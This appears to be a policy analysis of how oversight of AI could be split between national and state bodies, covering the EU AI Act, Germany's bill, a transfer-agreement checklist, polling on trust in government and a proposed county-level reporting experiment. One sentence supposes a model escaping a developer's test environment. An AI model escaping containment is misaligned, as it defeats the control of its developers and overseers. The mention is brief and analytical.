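The EU's AI Act centralizes the most technical work, so the 27 member countries don't each have to hire people who can test a frontier model. The European Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and its power to fine their developers began in August 2026. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

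The Act also lets countries call on a panel of independent scientific experts, possibly for a fee. A small country can therefore get help with a hard case without employing a specialist all year, though it still needs someone who can recognize when a case is hard enough to need the panel's help.

Each country had to name its supervisory authorities by August 2, 2025. Germany, France, Italy and Poland were among those that missed the deadline. These are large countries with many technical staff, so a shortage of experts is a poor explanation for their delays. Denmark, with a population of about six million, had passed its law in May. Italy passed one in September, and Germany's cabinet did not approve a bill until February 2026. Germany's government had collapsed in November 2024, and its ministries also had to settle which agencies would get the work.

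The German bill divides supervision by type of product:

- **The Federal Network Agency**, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, supervises any AI system that the bill does not assign elsewhere. It also runs a center to advise other authorities on difficult technical questions.
- **Existing product safety authorities** supervise AI built into products they already check, such as machinery and toys. Many of these authorities belong to Germany's 16 states.
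- **The federal financial regulator** supervises AI in financial services.
- **An independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency** handles sensitive uses, such as AI for police and border control.

A state machinery inspector can therefore keep inspecting machines and ask the federal center about the software. This division uses what each office already knows, but offices can disagree about who is responsible for which cases. Germany's data protection authorities, most of which are state bodies, objected that the Act itself assigns some of the sensitive cases to them.

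The EU's backstop is weaker than the NRC's. If a country fails to name an authority or understaffs it, the Commission can sue, but the case usually takes years. The Commission has no general power to take over the country's supervision in the meantime. Countries must report on their authorities' resources every two years, but no board scores their work or puts them on probation.

### A checklist for a transfer agreement

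An agreement to transfer AI oversight to a state should have five provisions. The time limits below are suggestions, since no such agreement exists for AI.

| Provision | What the agreement should require | Lesson behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry test** | The state names qualified staff, and they correctly investigate an invented incident before the transfer | Indiana's staff trained with federal inspectors first |
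| **Reserved powers** | A national body keeps frontier model testing and classified work | The NRC keeps reactors, and the EU's AI Office keeps general-purpose models |
| **Review** | A joint team scores the state every two years and scores the federal office in the same way | The NRC uses the same indicators for itself and the states |
| **Trigger for intervention** | A named federal official must decide within 24 hours if a dangerous incident is continuing and the state has not contained it | The EPA waited seven months in Flint |
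| **Route back** | Either side can end the agreement, and reports, open cases and staff contacts move to the federal office on a fixed date | Idaho's powers returned in a month without a gap |

If key people leave, the review should happen before the two years are up. Mississippi lost four key people in a month, and a small AI team could disappear just as quickly. The agreement should require the state to report any vacancy in a critical position within a few days, and the federal office should lend someone until the state fills it.

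Federal intervention should depend on whether the danger continues, regardless of what the state has done. Under this rule, Michigan's meetings and tests would not have stopped the EPA from acting. The official who decides should also have to record any refusal to intervene and the reasons for it, so that someone has to defend inaction.

A federal backstop requires a federal office that can take over a state's oversight work. If California gave up its oversight of frontier developers tomorrow, no federal agency would have the legal power to take it over. Congress would first have to create that power and fund a team large enough to use it. Until then, states can write most of the checklist into agreements with each other. For example, New York could test Illinois's investigators before relying on their findings, and either state could withdraw from the agreement. But neither could take over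 the other's office if it failed.

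## Using local trust without overrating it

A state office that cannot test a model may still have one advantage over a federal office, because residents may be readier to call it and to believe what it tells them. Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, argues that people turn first to state and local officials, both in sudden emergencies and when a problem grows slowly. Sanders runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety work in the states. The argument for state oversight from trust has three steps:

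1. People trust a government more the closer it is to them.
2. People who trust an office report problems to it and follow its advice.
3. More reports and better compliance make oversight work better.

Good polling supports the first step, though the polls were not about AI. The evidence for the other two steps is much weaker.

### Trust in local, state and federal government

Gallup asks Americans about their governments every September. In 2026, 67 percent trusted their local government and 55 percent trusted their state government, according to *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026). Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in the federal government's handling of both domestic and international problems was at a record low.

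The table adds four results from Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control*, Tuccille (2025), Route Fifty (2022) and Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*.

| Date and question | Local | State | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026: a great deal or fair amount of trust | 67% | 55% | Record low |
| September 2025: the same question | 65% | 59% | 38% on domestic problems, 45% on international ones |
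| 2025: "a lot" or "some" trust to act in society's best interest | 50% (state and local together) | 50% (state and local together) | 31% |
| 2022: a favorable view | 66% | 54% | Under a third |
| September 2025: trust to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time" | Not asked | Not asked | 17% |

The 17 percent and 38 percent figures for the federal government come from the same month, but they do not conflict, because doing right "most of the time" is a harder standard than deserving "a fair amount" of trust. The four-point fall in state trust between 2025 and 2026 could be sampling error.

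Gallup's wording makes it hard to compare trust across levels of government. *Americans' Trust in State, Local Governments* shows that Gallup asks about state governments "when it comes to handling state problems" and about local governments handling local ones, so people judge each government on its own job. Someone can trust a city to collect the trash but doubt that it could investigate an AI model. The 2025 question about society's best interest allows a fairer comparison because it was the same for every level, and the federal government trailed by 19 points on that question.

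Trust can also be specific to a task. In a May 2026 YouGov survey, more than six in ten adults trusted their local election officials to run fair elections, according to States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections*. Local officials have run elections for generations, and many voters have met them at a polling place. State AI offices are new and have no record to judge.

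Polls show more trust in local governments than in states, but the frontier AI laws assign oversight to states. California bars its cities from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk. A state that wants to benefit from local trust would have to work through county health departments, libraries and police, which residents already know.

In some of these numbers, trust depends more on party than on how local the government is. Gallup found that among people who support the president's party, trust in the federal government on domestic problems has averaged 71 percent this decade, higher than the public's trust in either state or local government. Among the president's opponents, it has averaged 18 percent. Trust can change quickly when the White House changes hands. In Bell's figures, the share of Democrats who trusted the federal government fell from 35 to 9 percent between May 2024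 and September 2025, while the Republican share rose from 11 to 26 percent.

Party gaps in trust are smaller for state and local governments than for the federal government. In 2025, 68 percent of Democrats, 62 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents trusted their state government. For local government, the shares were 79, 61 and 62 percent.

### Which level people want to regulate AI

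Although people trust state governments more than Washington, most do not choose the states to oversee AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,330 adults that asked whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating" AI.

| | Federal government | State governments | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
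| All adults | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Democrats | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| Independents | 48% | 21% | 30% |
| Republicans | 48% | 15% | 37% |

Democrats were the most likely to want federal leadership, only months after their trust in Washington hit a record low. They may want a capable federal regulator while distrusting the current administration. A third of all respondents were not sure, so many people have probably not thought much about the question and could change their answers as they hear more.

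Voters can also prefer a national AI law and still want the states to act until Congress passes one. In a 2025 poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption, voters opposed blocking state AI laws by about three to one.

Other polls measure only whether people want more AI regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 65 percent of respondents, and 53 percent of Republicans, said "the government" had done too little. In a Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). These results show demand for action but not a preference for the states over Washington.

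### Whether trust changes what people do

The best-known American evidence on trust and reporting concerns the police, who are usually local officials. In February 2005, a Milwaukee newspaper revealed that off-duty officers had severely beaten a Black man named Frank Jude. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) compared 911 calls after the story with the number that earlier patterns predicted. It estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls over the following year, a drop of 17 percent, and that more than half of the missing calls would have come from Black neighborhoods.

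This before-and-after design can support a causal claim if the prediction is sound and nothing else changed the number of calls at the same time. Michael Zoorob challenged the prediction in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020). He found that the result depended on one unusual week at the end of the data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the effect on calls was no longer statistically significant. Desmond and his colleagues defended their finding in a reply. The study also did not measure trust, so even a real drop in calls could have come from fear of the police. The study is therefore weak evidence that trust leads people to report.

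Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein, Fotini Christia and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda to test whether community policing builds trust. Police in randomly chosen areas held more meetings with residents and patrolled more on foot. On average, this did not increase residents' trust in the police or their cooperation with them. The researchers suggested several reasons, including that officers often lacked the resources to act on what residents told them. A state AI office with two employees would also struggle to act on reports if it advertised a hotline.

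Studies of health advice also have trouble separating trust from other causes. Guy Grossman and colleagues (2020) used phone location data from about 3,100 US counties to study how movement changed in March 2020 when governors recommended staying at home but had not yet ordered it. People moved around less after the recommendations, especially in Democratic-leaning counties, so state advice did seem to change behavior. The study cannot show how much of the difference between counties came from trust in the governor, because the counties also differed in jobs, population density and views of the virus.

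There may be room for state guidance because fewer people trust federal information. The share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal health care information fell from 26 percent in 2024 to 16 percent in 2026, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). But people who lose trust in federal information won't necessarily trust state information instead.

### Party loyalty and knowledge of state government

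Political scientist Daniel Hopkins argues in *The Increasingly United States* (2018) that American politics has become nationalized. People increasingly vote for governor the way they vote for president, and they pay less attention to state politics, partly because they have moved from local to national news. When they tell a pollster they trust their state, they may be expressing loyalty to the party that runs it.

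Polls show that people tend to trust their state government more when their own party runs it. In 2022, three-quarters of Republicans in states that their party fully controlled had a favorable view of their state government, according to the Pew Research Center. The effect is hard to see in national averages because Republican-led and Democratic-led states largely cancel out. Gallup found a similar pattern in 2003, with people trusting their state more when the governor belonged to their party.

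This is awkward for the frontier laws, since Democratic governors signed all three. Republicans in California, New York and Illinois may be less willing to report a problem to the new offices, even if AI harms them just as often. AI is so far a somewhat less partisan issue than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* compared opinions on whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, and the gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 points.

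Many people also know little about the government they say they trust. In a 2018 Johns Hopkins University survey of 1,500 adults, about a third could not name their governor, and fewer than one in five could name their state legislators. Few residents are likely to have heard of DIGIT, New York's new AI office. Even residents who trust the state can't report a problem if they don't know where to send the report, and their trust is weak evidence that the office does good work.

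### When a trusted office lacks skill

Suppose the public sends an office 100 reports a year, of which 10 are serious, and the staff have time to investigate 50. A trust-building campaign then doubles the reports to 200, of which 20 are serious. The next table uses these invented numbers to show how many serious cases the office investigates on average.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
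|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot tell which reports are serious | 5 | 5 |
| Staff can tell which reports are serious | 10 | 20 |

If the office can't sort reports by seriousness, it gains nothing from receiving twice as many. If fewer than one in ten of the new reports were serious, it would investigate fewer serious cases than before. A state should therefore train someone to sort reports before it spends money on publicity.

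Trust in an office that is wrong can also hurt people. Michigan officials told Flint residents for months that their water was safe, and those who believed them kept drinking it. The resident who took her complaint about lead to the EPA was better served by the more distant government. An AI office could mislead people in the same way by repeating a developer's claim that a fault is fixed, and the residents who trust the office most would be most at risk.

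### What local officials know

A better argument for state oversight is that state and local officials know who uses AI in their area, which agencies have bought it, and what normal results look like. This argument does not depend on trust. Sanders points out that states administer Medicaid and are the main regulators of health care, education and insurance.

Suppose a county benefits office adopts an AI system and starts rejecting twice as many applications as before. Caseworkers could notice within a week, because they know how many rejections are usual and can recognize applicants who should have qualified. A federal laboratory might test the same model and find nothing wrong, since the fault could lie in how the county connected it to old records. The caseworkers could find the problem without first winning anyone's trust, but they would need someone to report it to.

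Local knowledge is much less useful when a model escapes from a developer's test environment. Residents and county staff see nothing until the model reaches a system they use, and then they see only the damage. The engineers who work out the cause don't need to be local.

### What trust could add to each task

Incident response has the most to gain from local trust. Members of the public can report harms that developers do not know about or do not have to disclose, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. They may also be more likely to act on a warning from a familiar county health department. Trust matters most to whistleblowers, who risk their careers by contacting the state, but their trust depends far more on whether the office keeps names confidential than on whether it is nearby.

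Local trust helps when a state issues guidance to schools, hospitals and small agencies, because they can ignore voluntary advice. A frontier developer's lawyers will read the state's rules whether or not they trust the state.

Local trust can help states find witnesses for enforcement cases. The state suits over ChatGPT need parents and users willing to hand over private conversations and testify about them. But trust doesn't help the state's lawyers interpret server logs or question a developer's engineers.

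### A test using reports per resident

A state could measure whether a local reporting channel helps by opening it in some counties first. Officials would pick 20 counties, choose 10 of them at random for an early start, and open the channel in the others a year later. They would count AI reports per 100,000 residents from every county throughout, including complaints that reach the attorney general or the police. The effect is:

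(change in the early counties) − (change in the late counties)

Suppose monthly reports rise from 2 to 5 per 100,000 in the early counties and from 2 to 3 in the others, perhaps because of national news about an AI accident. The channel added 2 reports per 100,000, whereas a before-and-after comparison in the early counties alone would give 3.

That would show the channel works, but not that trust is the reason, since a new phone number is also more convenient. To separate trust from convenience, the state could mail households the same notice with the same number and randomly vary whether the county health department, the state AI office or a federal agency appears as the sponsor. All three would have to agree to sponsor the channel so that no notice is misleading. If the county's name brings in more reports, people are responding to the sponsor, either because they trust it or because they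 recognize it. A short survey in the same areas could help distinguish trust from recognition.

The state should count confirmed reports separately, because a channel that attracts only mistaken ones wastes staff time. It should also record how long staff take to respond, and compare the number of reports from Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning areas. If reports rise only where the governor's party is popular, the channel depends on party loyalty.

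Small states would need to collect reports for longer to detect a change. At 2 reports per 100,000 people a month, Wyoming would produce about 12 a month, and chance alone could easily move that to 8 or 16. Over a year it would produce about 141, enough to detect a doubling but not a 10 percent increase.

New York and Illinois have until January 1, 2027, to record a clean baseline of how many AI complaints their existing hotlines receive. Even if their new offices accept public reports statewide from the first day, the states can advertise in a random half of their counties first.
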